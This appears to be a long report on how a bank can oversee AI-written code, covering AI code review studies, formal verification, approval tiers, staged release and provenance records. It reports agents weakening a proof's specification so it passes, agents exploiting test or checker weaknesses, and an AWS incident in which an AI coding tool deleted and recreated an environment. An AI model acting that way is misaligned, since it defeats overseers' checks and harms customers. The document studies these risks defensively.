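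The checkers' individual miss rates matter as well as their independence. Two checkers that each miss 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, would jointly miss 12%. Two that each miss 30% would jointly miss about 17%, even with a lower correlation of 0.39.

### Using another AI to review the code

Asking the agent to review its own work in the same conversation is a poor substitute for a separate check. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judged code more leniently when it appeared in their own earlier output than when a user presented the same code in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect. These results support reviewing code in a fresh session, even with the same model.

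Models differ greatly in how well they review their own work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested ten models on modernising old code without changing its behaviour, then on judging their own results. The models approved 31.7% of the 262 rewrites that had changed the code's behaviour. Five models missed almost none of their own mistakes, while the other five missed between 20% and 100%. The models that made the most mistakes were not always the worst at finding them.

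Adding a review by a different model sometimes helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that produced the material and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the advantage may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify some records of the same-model reviews.

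The order can also matter. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could rewrite the solution but not run it.

| Author | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

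When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it replaced correct solutions with wrong ones more often than it fixed incorrect ones. A reviewer that only reports problems cannot directly break correct code, but someone still has to judge whether its objections are right.

Estimates of how many real defects AI reviewers find vary widely. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. The best systems used GPT-5 models, which are no longer the latest, and found about a third of the defects. The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments could easily overestimate how many defects it finds.

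Newer models do considerably better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested AI reviewers on 1,000 known bugs from open-source projects. The best detection rate rose from 47.7% with a model from February 2026 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had originally caught and missed, so the human rate of about half reflects that choice. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs people had missed, which brought the combined total to 82.1%.

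The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases, which may resemble a bank's systems more closely. The bugs there more often depended on knowledge that was not in the diff. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes, as people do. In 95.6% of reviews the model opened the file containing the bug, but it identified the bug in only 56.2%. Reviewers spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour. The study found that combining reviews by three different models worked no better than combining three by the same model.

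AI reviewers can raise false alarms too. Cuadron and Gupta found that models asked whether a finished implementation was correct were right only 53% of the time. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested 12 models on reviewing descriptions of computer hardware. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty descriptions, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 97 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would also reject 18 correct changes, but at 59% it would reject 531, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

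A reliable outside check is more useful than another opinion. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that a request had failed a hidden test, without explaining what was wrong, and allowed one repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Repairs sometimes damaged other features, so testers need to rerun the whole test suite after each repair.

### The argument for not reading the code

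If reviewers miss many faults and automated tests are improving, it may make sense to stop reading the code. The best-known advocate of this is Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*. On 23 July 2026 he wrote that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", because he could not otherwise benefit from their productivity. He relied instead on what he called extreme constraints, including unit tests, Gherkin tests (which describe expected behaviour in structured everyday language), mutation testing and quality measurements. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) reports that he compared reading an agent's code to reading a compiler's output. Torvalds had used the same comparison sarcastically in the Linux debate.

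Other experienced programmers partly agreed. In *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*, Kindel (2026), who led teams working on parts of Windows, thought Martin was right. Willison (2026) wrote that looking over every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change. In a statement that Willison quoted in September, Cherny, the Anthropic engineer, said the company's safeguards include daily fuzzing by Claude, tests of the whole product, and automated code and security reviews.

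Martin soon modified his approach. On 19 August he wrote that he "barely" looked at the code and that controlling the agents took hard, focused work. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) reports that he then described a loop in which agents diagnose problems in the running application, fix them, audit the fixes and repair whatever the audit finds. He had also moved away from heavy specification in advance. *The $1 House Still Needs a Site Survey* (Reehals, 2026) recounts his analogy of a house where every alteration costs a dollar. The owner would build the house, walk through it and move the stairs if necessary, rather than pay an architect thousands for a perfect plan.

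The analogy fits a payment ledger less well than software that its owner can try out and easily correct, because correcting a mistake in a ledger may mean recovering money from thousands of customers.

In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) writes that Martin had "walked back" his use of these constraints by October. Seemann first responded to the July post by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He reconsidered because people who read code have always missed errors. He thinks software engineering depends on making predictions about software that tests can quickly prove wrong, and that people can do this without reading the code. He sees no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by AI, which would need to be better than the human one but not perfect. He does not claim that this has happened yet, and he warns that the most common mistake in test-driven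 development is failing to write a test. A lower rate of defects would not settle who is liable for the remaining ones.

Martin's original position is strongest when the constraints don't come from the agent that wrote the code. If the bank approves the refund rules, a fresh verifier turns them into tests, and those tests kill nearly all the mutants, the bank has better evidence than it would get from a hurried reading of the diff. But when one agent writes the code, the tests and the audit from a one-line request, adding more tests may only make the same misreading look more convincing.

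Reading can also reveal problems that the requirements don't cover. Suppose the ledger change refunds every fee correctly but also copies customers' names into an unprotected log file. The refund tests would all pass, but someone reading the diff might ask why the names are there. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* concludes that the evidence supports removing human reviewers only from narrow changes whose failure would do little harm. By that standard, most changes to a payment ledger would still need a human reviewer.

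## Machine-checked proofs and the specification

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that code meets its specification. The proof can cover every possible input, whereas tests check only the inputs that a person or program has chosen.

Someone first has to write the specification in logic. For a single function, this usually means preconditions, which state what must be true when the function starts, and postconditions, which state what must be true when it finishes. For example, a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, needs no precondition. Its postcondition is that the result equals *x* or *y* and is at least as large as both. Suppose the code returns *x* if *x* ≥ *y*, and otherwise returns *y*. If *x* ≥ *y*, the result is *x*, which is at least as large as both numbers. Otherwise *y* is larger than *x*, so returning *y* also satisfies the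 postcondition. These two cases cover every pair of numbers, so the proof is complete without anyone running the code.

A program then checks the proof. In proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, a small core checks each step against the rules of logic. Tools such as Dafny and Frama-C work out much of the proof automatically from hints in the code, so their users must trust a larger program.

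Machine-checked proofs are well suited to AI-generated code. A fluent explanation can persuade a reviewer that faulty code works, but a sound checker rejects a proof with a faulty step, however well it reads. People don't need to trust the agent or read its proof, which may be much longer than the code, but they do need to read the specification, because the checker cannot verify that it describes what they want.

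### A specification for a money transfer

Suppose a bank asks an agent for a function that transfers money between accounts and specifies only that the total of all balances must stay the same. Anna has €500, Ben has €100 and Carla has €50. Anna wants to pay Ben €100.

| What the function does | Anna | Ben | Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the correct transfer | €400 | €200 | €50 | €650 |
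| Does nothing | €500 | €100 | €50 | €650 |
| Pays Carla instead of Ben | €400 | €100 | €150 | €650 |

The total was €650 before the transfer, so all three functions meet the specification, and a checker would be right to accept a proof for any of them.

To write the missing conditions, let *p* be the payer's account, *q* the recipient's and *a* the amount. Let *b*(*k*) be the balance of account *k* before the transfer and *b*′(*k*) its balance afterwards.

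Preconditions: *p* ≠ *q*, *a* > 0 and *b*(*p*) ≥ *a*

Postconditions:

*b*′(*p*) = *b*(*p*) − *a*

*b*′(*q*) = *b*(*q*) + *a*

*b*′(*k*) = *b*(*k*) for every other account *k*

The function that does nothing now fails because Anna's balance has to fall by €100. The one that pays Carla fails because Ben's balance has to rise and Carla's has to stay the same. The bank no longer needs its original condition, since the changes add up to −*a* + *a* + 0 = 0.

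The last postcondition is a frame condition, which states what the function must not change. Frame conditions in AI-written specifications are often wrong. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) tested a system that analyses which parts of memory a function uses before an AI model writes the specification. The system produced correct frame conditions for 92.9% of 84 functions from real C programs, compared with about a third for the best earlier method.

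The preconditions also need care. Suppose the code reads both balances, then writes the payer's new balance, then the recipient's. If Anna transfers €100 to herself, the second write replaces the first, and her balance rises from €500 to €600. The proof still holds because the precondition *p* ≠ *q* excludes this case. The calling program has to prevent such transfers, and if it is an unverified web form, it may not.

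The bank could instead require the function to refuse such requests and leave every balance unchanged. But if the specification lets the function refuse any request, a function that refuses every request will satisfy it. The specification therefore has to state that the function refuses only when *p* = *q*, *a* ≤ 0 or *b*(*p*) < *a*.

Even this specification allows the bank to pay twice when it receives the same request twice, because each transfer is correct by itself. To prevent this, the specification has to refer to earlier payments. A proof also can't correct a misunderstanding of policy. If the specification for refunds treats a cancelled transfer as a returned one, software proved to meet it will wrongly refund the fee for every cancelled transfer.

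### What testing found in seL4 and CompCert

A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside it, including the hardware, the compiler and the proof checker. Two older projects show how much these assumptions matter, because people have tested or used their proved code for years.

The first is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. The proof took about 20 person-years. On some processors a further proof covers the compiled program, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

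seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The hardware must work as specified, and devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. On ARM processors, about 340 lines of assembly code (low-level processor instructions) must be correct, and the proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof that programs cannot read one another's secrets does not cover timing leaks, such as one program inferring something from how long another takes.

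seL4's developers report no departures from the specification in about 10,000 lines of verified code over more than 15 years of testing and use. In the same period, seL4 had small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and the compiler. This is the project's own account, and it counts only departures from the specification. Commenters in an online discussion, *The SeL4 Microkernel*, say the kernel once overwrote a message it had just created. The specification had allowed this, so the developers had to amend the proof as well as the code. The commenters disagreed about how serious the fault was, but it shows that code can match its specification and still be wrong.

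CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs across 11 compilers. Six bugs in an unproved early stage of CompCert made it silently produce wrong code. Two others arose because its model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, though a later tool caught the invalid instructions. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proved middle stages, while every other compiler they tested had some in its middle stages.

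A newer test, on software that AI agents both wrote and proved, had a similar outcome. Ten agents built a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent tested it on about 106 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the library's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses, and a crash in an unproved part of the library that reads archive files.

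One of the library's main theorems guarantees that compressing and then decompressing data under one gigabyte returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both left their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. As with the transfer that does nothing, a reader has to check what else the developers proved.

### Faults in the proof checker

A small checker can still have bugs. On 28 July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. Nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. According to a post-mortem quoted in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a project with a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole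 numbers, had passed both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda.

A proof can also rely on extra assumptions that a passing check doesn't reveal. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept. Lean's logical definition of a text operation returned an empty string where the compiled version returned the whole text. The security firm used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The proof relied on an option that requires the reader to trust the compiler as well, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included this.

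Such bugs are probably a smaller risk than a wrong specification, since developers fixed these quickly and nobody would write most of the false proofs by accident. But agents sometimes exploit weaknesses in tests, and they might also exploit bugs in a checker. A bank should therefore check an agent's proof in a separate process that the agent can't alter, preferably with a second checker too, and read the proof's list of assumptions.

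### How well AI writes proofs and specifications

AI has become very good at proving statements that people supply. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave a general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, statements from existing verification projects. The agent proved all of them without expert help, including all 318 in a library where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 725 of 782 programs (92.7%) in a standard test for the Dafny language. Work that once took specialists years may therefore become cheap enough for ordinary critical software.

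AI is less reliable at turning a request into a specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to translate 581 programming-contest problems into logic. The researchers then ran the specifications on test cases, including inputs that contestants had designed to break wrong solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, though newer models may do better. Some specifications accepted wrong answers, some rejected right ones, and others left out conditions on the input. An AI judge that read the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the tests exposed.

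A specification can also be nearly empty. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing verified programs. On one set of simple problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny had checked properties such as whether each of these programs would finish, but not whether its answer was right. The method's sample prompt had no postconditions either, so the result reflects the instructions more than the model's ability. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification.

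The researchers' own system requires such a reference, yet on two other sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. In one of their illustrations of how this can happen, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A function that always returns 0 meets this specification, even though 0 is the wrong answer for a list such as 5, 3, 7.

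Reviewers can spot a missing postcondition fairly easily, but one that is only slightly too weak is harder to notice and may be more common. *Re:Form* (2025) classified 115 failures by models trained to write Dafny specifications. Sixty were weaker than the reference specification, and only four were trivial. Published test sets also contain weak specifications. In a small manual check of successful results, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

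An AI that sees the code may copy its mistakes into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs and their original requirements, without mentioning the faults. A faithful specification should make the proof fail. The researchers could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the other specifications were invalid, wrong or too complex to classify.

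Frama-C accepted between 33 and 83 of the faulty programs, depending on the model. More than half of the specifications in these cases described the faulty behaviour as correct. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, and their automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgement, so the exact rates are uncertain. The result is still a good reason to write the specification before showing an AI the code.

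When a proof fails, an agent can make it pass by correcting the code or by weakening the specification. *LiveFMBench* (2026) describes a model that had to prove that every element of a list was zero, but changed the statement to allow ones as well. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) found that letting a model repair failed attempts helped only if the model could not delete parts of the specification. Once a person has approved a specification, the agent should therefore not be able to edit it.

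### Use in critical systems

Companies already use proofs for some critical software. Airbus has verified fly-by-wire (electronic flight control) software, according to Yang and colleagues. According to a June 2026 presentation from Lean, Amazon Web Services has deployed verified code that adds random noise to data to protect privacy, and engineers are verifying Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt as they rewrite it in the Rust language. In finance, Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, describes proofs of cryptographic components for the Ethereum blockchain in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*.

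Most of these components have precise mathematical definitions that rarely change. A bank's refund policy, by contrast, may change every year and have exceptions that nobody has written down. Even if proofs became easier to produce, someone would still have to decide what the policy is.

### What the approver signs

If the transfer function has a proof, the head of payments signs the specification and the proof's assumptions, with engineers' help on the technical ones. She does not have to certify that every line of code is correct. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) cites the view that a formal guarantee "concentrates" the remaining doubt on its assumptions.

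| What she accepts | How the bank can check it |
|---|---|
| The specification describes the transfers the bank wants | Confirm that it allows correct outcomes and rejects wrong ones, such as paying Carla |
| Other programs meet the preconditions | Prove those programs too, or make the function check its inputs |
| The database and hardware behave as the proof assumes | Test them, including during crashes and simultaneous transfers |
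| The compiler and proof checker work correctly | Test the compiled program and recheck the proof with a second checker |

She can read the specification more easily if each condition comes with the sentence of bank policy it represents. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) proposes a similar method, in which an AI splits a request into small requirements and links each part of the specification to one of them. A requirement with no matching condition is then easy to spot, though the method can't reveal one nobody thought of.

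A specification can still take a lot of effort to understand. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. The transfer conditions are far shorter, but a whole ledger would need many more of them. The bank has to allow time to read them, even if an agent can produce the code and proof in an afternoon.

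Even with a proof, reviewers have a reason to read the code. The transfer specification covers only balances, so a proof against it, like the refund tests, would not catch code that also copies customers' names into a log file.

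## Change size, approval levels, staged release and records

Whatever evidence a bank gathers about a change, it still has to decide how much one person reviews at a time, who that person is, how many customers get the new version first and what record to keep. Each procedure takes time, so the bank should know which failure the procedure is meant to prevent.

### Splitting large changes

A reviewer may lose track of a 10,000-line change or give up on it, so a bank can require an agent to submit it in parts small enough to read attentively. Each part should make sense by itself and leave the software working after the merge, so that staff can also withdraw it separately. Splitting the change adds work, because someone has to plan the parts and each one needs its own description, test run and approval. If a reviewer requires a correction to an early part, the agent may have to rewrite later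 ones.

*What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) asked developers to rate guidelines for using AI, including one that AI should deliver its work in self-contained pieces that a person can review. Among those who gave a definite answer, 92% wanted to adopt that guideline. One participant thought a large pull request was sometimes fine if someone reviewed all of it and the testing was "proportionally big". That makes sense when the parts mean little on their own.

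Splitting a change can also hide a fault that appears only when the parts are combined. Suppose a payment service stores each payment's idempotency key for 30 days, and the bank's app retries a failed payment for ten minutes. One part of the change cuts the storage time to an hour to save space, and its reviewer approves it because an hour is much longer than ten minutes. Another part lets the app retry for 24 hours to help customers who lose their connection, and its reviewer approves it because 24 hours is much shorter than 30 days.

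| Service stores keys for | App retries for | Result of a late retry |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 minutes | One charge |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | One charge |
| 30 days | 24 hours | One charge |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | Possible second charge |

Both reviewers were right about the code they reviewed, and each part would pass tests against the existing system. Once both parts are in use, someone whose phone reconnects after two hours can be charged twice.

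Splitting a change can leave many possible interactions between its parts. If an agent splits a change to 100 functions into ten equal parts, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs of edited functions fall within a single part. The other 4,500 pairs, or 91%, span two parts, and reviewers assigned to a single part aren't responsible for checking them.

A fault in how operations interact can cause a serious outage. In October 2025, a race condition in the automated system that manages internet addresses for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, erased the regional address of its database service, DynamoDB, and the disruption spread. Hall (2026) stresses in *AI code quality* that the published cause was not AI-written code. There is also no sign that splitting a change hid the fault. But each operation in a race condition can be correct by itself, so reading the operations separately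 is a poor way to find the fault.

A bank can reduce this risk by requiring a list of each part's assumptions about the others, such as "the service keeps keys for longer than the app retries". One person then checks these assumptions against the combined change, and the bank tests the assembled version before any customer uses it.

It also helps not to reward people for the number of changes they make, because a team with a target for merged changes has a reason to split work that belongs together. In an October 2026 memo to Amazon's software engineers, the company's engineering leaders called counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures, although they had found that such counts currently correlate well with useful results (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*).

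### Sorting changes by consequence and reversibility

Time spent reviewing help pages leaves less time for reviewing the ledger, so a bank can sort changes into tiers by how much harm a mistake could do and how far the bank could undo it. Restoring the old code is usually easier than undoing the harm. If a change makes the bank wrongly keep a €2 fee, the bank can restore the old version and credit the customers. But restoring the old version won't bring back money sent abroad to the wrong person, and nothing can make customers' names private again after a leak.

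The length of a change is a poor guide to the approval level it needs, because someone can raise a trading system's order limit from 1,000 to 10,000 by typing one zero. AI authorship is not a reliable guide either, because people often fail to disclose it, as the Linux kernel project found. An approval level based on the system a change affects doesn't depend on disclosure.

Sorting changes into approval tiers takes effort, and a developer in a hurry will prefer a lower tier. The bank can automatically set a minimum tier for each part of the codebase, let people raise it, and forbid agents to lower it. When a change is submitted in several parts, the combined change should take the tier of its most dangerous part. Otherwise, a developer could get a risky change through as ten harmless-looking ones.

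### Who may approve each level

Naming approvers for each tier prevents a change from going to whoever is free, who may lack the competence or authority to judge it. However, changes then queue for a few senior people, so each needs a deputy.

A bank also has to choose which decisions an agent may never make alone. Choudhuri and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on what developers think about this. In 2025 they asked 860 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and turned the answers into 35 guidelines. In August and September 2026, another 258 developers rated the guidelines, 217 of them at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub and 41 at the drug company Pfizer. The table shows guidelines that reserve a decision for people, and its percentages exclude "unsure" answers.

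| Guideline | Relevant to my work | Want to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| AI holds consequential code changes for human sign-off | 98% | 94% |
| AI does not make or finalise decisions critical to security or performance | 91% | 84% |
| AI does not infer unstated requirements or decide on architecture or business logic | 92% | 84% |
| AI does not certify the correctness or quality of its own output | 91% | 83% |
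| AI does not alter live systems, critical infrastructure or access controls on its own | 91% | 86% |
| AI does not make emergency decisions or contact stakeholders on its own | 81% | 84% |

Under the guideline on unstated requirements, the agent that had to guess whether a cancelled transfer counts as a returned one should have stopped and asked. One participant suggested that whether an agent asks should depend on the risk, because constant questions interrupt work but silent assumptions about important matters are dangerous.

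Some developers disagreed with the limits. One thought agents should be able to fix routine problems in live systems while a person stayed in control. Another expected people would not keep up with the volume and wanted better automatic checks. A participant who supported human approval wanted governance tools, rather than prompts, to enforce it. A deployment system that requires approval can block a change even if the agent ignores a written instruction to wait.

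The study measured opinions, and Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that developers may endorse rules they wouldn't follow. Only 8.3% of the Microsoft developers invited to the second survey responded, and four of the five other companies the researchers approached declined to take part. The ratings at Pfizer, which works under strict regulation, did not differ significantly from those at Microsoft, but 41 people are too few to rule out a difference. The researchers did not test whether following the guidelines reduces faults.

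### Requiring a second approver

When two people must approve a change, one person's mistake, haste or dishonesty is not enough to let a bad change through. Some financial rules require this separation of duties. Neither approver should be the developer who instructed the agent.

A second approver adds review hours and delay, and may not double the protection. Each approver may check less carefully because the other is also reviewing, and two people who read the same diff and the same description may miss the same fault. The bank gets more from them if they do different work. One could read the code while the other checks the software's behaviour against bank policy without seeing the agent's description. Urgent fixes need an exception, such as letting one approver sign off immediately and the second within a working day.

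AWS added a second-person check after an incident in December 2025. Engineers had let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and it went on to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that this caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool customers use to calculate costs. Amazon called the event extremely limited and attributed it to misconfigured access controls, which it said could happen with any tool. It still announced new safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". That review takes place before someone gets access to live systems, which matters because an agent with access can do damage without submitting a diff.

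### The Amazon outages of March 2026

The best-known report of a company requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes concerns Amazon's shopping site, but Amazon says it never introduced such a rule. The site failed several times in early March 2026. On 2 March it showed customers the wrong delivery times. For nearly six hours on 5 March, many customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives reported losses of 120,000 orders from the first incident and 6.3 million from the second.

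On 10 March the Financial Times reported on a briefing note for an engineering meeting that day. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected a large part of the system, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed engineers senior to them to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

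Amazon replied publicly the next day that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon specifically denied requiring senior sign-off for junior and mid-level engineers.

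*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document, and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders* reports that an internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as a primary contributor to the 2 March incident. Amazon maintains that the cause of the one incident involving AI tools was "unrelated to AI".

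The two sides disagree less about AI's role than the headlines suggest, because an engineer who acts on an AI tool's bad advice has made an AI-assisted change even if the AI wrote no code. The two sides do contradict each other on the sign-off rule, possibly because the note described a plan that Amazon dropped or never meant to apply so widely. No public evidence confirms or rules this out.

Amazon then reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect ordering and payment. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider. The changes also had to pass automated reliability checks. These rules applied to any change to those systems, whether or not AI had helped make it, so they are compatible with Amazon's denial. The reports date from the start of the reset, so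 they cannot show whether it reduced outages.

A senior engineer might have caught the bad advice or trusted the same outdated wiki. Amazon concluded that its systems had let one engineering team's error "have broader impact than it should have". Releasing changes gradually could fix that, but requiring more sign-offs would not.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a small share of traffic goes to the new version while the old one handles the rest. Software compares the two, and staff increase the share in steps if the results stay good. If a measure crosses a set limit, the system automatically sends all traffic back to the old version (a rollback). Staged release limits the harm from faults that reviewers and tests missed.

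Consider a bank that handles a million payments a day, with a fault that charges one customer in 10,000 twice, at an average of €100. A full release would cause 100 double charges a day, or €10,000. If 1% of payments go to the new version, it handles 10,000 a day and causes about one double charge. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in *n* payments is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

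The chance of seeing the fault at least once is 63% after one day (*n* = 10,000) and 95% after three days (*n* = 30,000). The expected cost over those three days is €300, compared with €30,000 under a full release. A bank that widens the release after an hour has learned very little about a fault this rare.

The calculation assumes the monitoring can detect a double charge. A payment service that charges someone twice may report two successes and no errors, so a monitor that counts only errors would miss the fault. The bank needs a monitor that checks for two charges with the same key. A short release stage also misses faults that appear only at the end of the month, or when a duplicate return message arrives after 31 days.

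When two versions run side by side, the bank should keep each customer on one version. Otherwise, if the old version takes a payment and the new one handles the retry, the new one may not recognise the key. The old version must also be able to read any records the new one has written, or a rollback will fail. A rollback restores only the software, so staff still have to return the extra €100.

A braking controller is much less suited to this method because its first failure might be a fatal crash, whereas the bank's is a €100 error that the bank can repay. Suppose a carmaker installs new software in 10,000 cars that each drive 40 kilometres a day, and the software fails once every 10 million kilometres. The cars cover 400,000 kilometres a day, so the carmaker would wait 25 days on average for the first failure.

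If a braking update is faulty, a carmaker also has to send out another update and wait for each car to install it, because it can't redirect a moving car's braking to an older version on another server. Until then, cars keep running the faulty version. The carmaker can still release an update to a few cars first to limit how many are exposed, but it needs strong evidence of safety before updating the first one. Simulation and supervised road tests supply some of that evidence, as does running the new software in the background while the old software controls the car, and comparing their braking commands.

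### Provenance records

If an approved change fails six months later, investigators need to know which agent wrote it, what it was told to do and who reviewed it. A provenance record contains this information and can help an organisation find every change that a compromised tool affected. Kainan and Hershman propose a format for such records, called agentic process evidence.

Their system saves a log of every agent session, with the prompts, the agent's replies, each tool it used and the results. When someone commits the code (saves the edits as a version with its own identifier), the system produces a signed statement about that commit. The statement must name an accountable owner, the agent software and its version, the start and end times, and the result. Optional fields list the models, tools, company policies, task and reviewers. A bank that wants proof of review would have to make the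 reviewer field compulsory and require that the reviewer is not the owner.

The statement identifies the commit and each log by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone edits a log, its hash no longer matches the one in the statement. Editing the code produces a different commit, which the old statement doesn't cover. This would catch an agent that changed the ledger code after the reviewer approved it.

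The record helps control changes when a gate checks it before merging or deployment. The gate confirms that an authorised system signed the statement, that the statement refers to the right commit and that the hashes match. It can then apply simple rules, such as requiring that the bank permits the model or that the statement names a reviewer. The gate must block any change that has no record. On GitHub, a required check marked "skipped" counts as satisfied, so Kainan and Hershman warn that the check must fail when the record is missing.

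A valid signature shows who recorded a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true or the record complete. The signature will still be valid if the statement lists a reviewer who only glanced at the diff. If a developer used a second agent on a laptop that the system doesn't monitor, the record will omit that session. The signature also doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the record. For these reasons, the proposal keeps the logs and the signing key where the agent can't reach them.

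Some rules, such as one requiring the agent to keep to its task, are too vague to check with a simple comparison. Kainan and Hershman suggest that an AI model could read the logs and judge whether the agent complied, but then the gate is only as reliable as that model. Full logs may also contain customers' data, which the bank has to protect. The proposal comes from a vendor and describes the components without reporting a trial, so its benefits and drawbacks in practice are unknown.

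### A tiered procedure for one payment change

Suppose the bank wants its app to retry failed payments for up to 24 hours, and expects a coding agent to write about 10,000 lines. The bank plans these parts:

| Part | Lines | Worst likely result | Tier | Approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording in the app and help pages | 1,000 | Confused customers | 1 | One developer |
| Staff screen that lists retries | 2,500 | Staff overlook a delayed payment | 2 | One payments engineer |
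| Storage of payment keys | 1,500 | Customers pay twice | 3 | A payments engineer and a database engineer |
| Retry logic | 1,000 | Customers pay twice | 3 | Two payments engineers |
| The agent's own tests | 4,000 | False confidence | None | Quick look only |

The developer who instructs the agent cannot be one of the approvers. At 300 lines an hour, two people who each read the 2,500 lines in Tier 3 need about 17 hours in total, and one person needs about 8 hours for Tier 2. Tier 1 takes 2 hours at 500 lines an hour. The total is about 27 hours, compared with 33 for one person to read everything at the slower rate, and most of that time goes to the code that can charge customers twice. Reviewers only skim the agent's tests because separate tests will supply the evidence.

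1. Before the agent starts, the head of payments approves the rules in writing. A payment and all its retries must produce one charge, retries must stop after 24 hours, and the service must store keys for 30 days.
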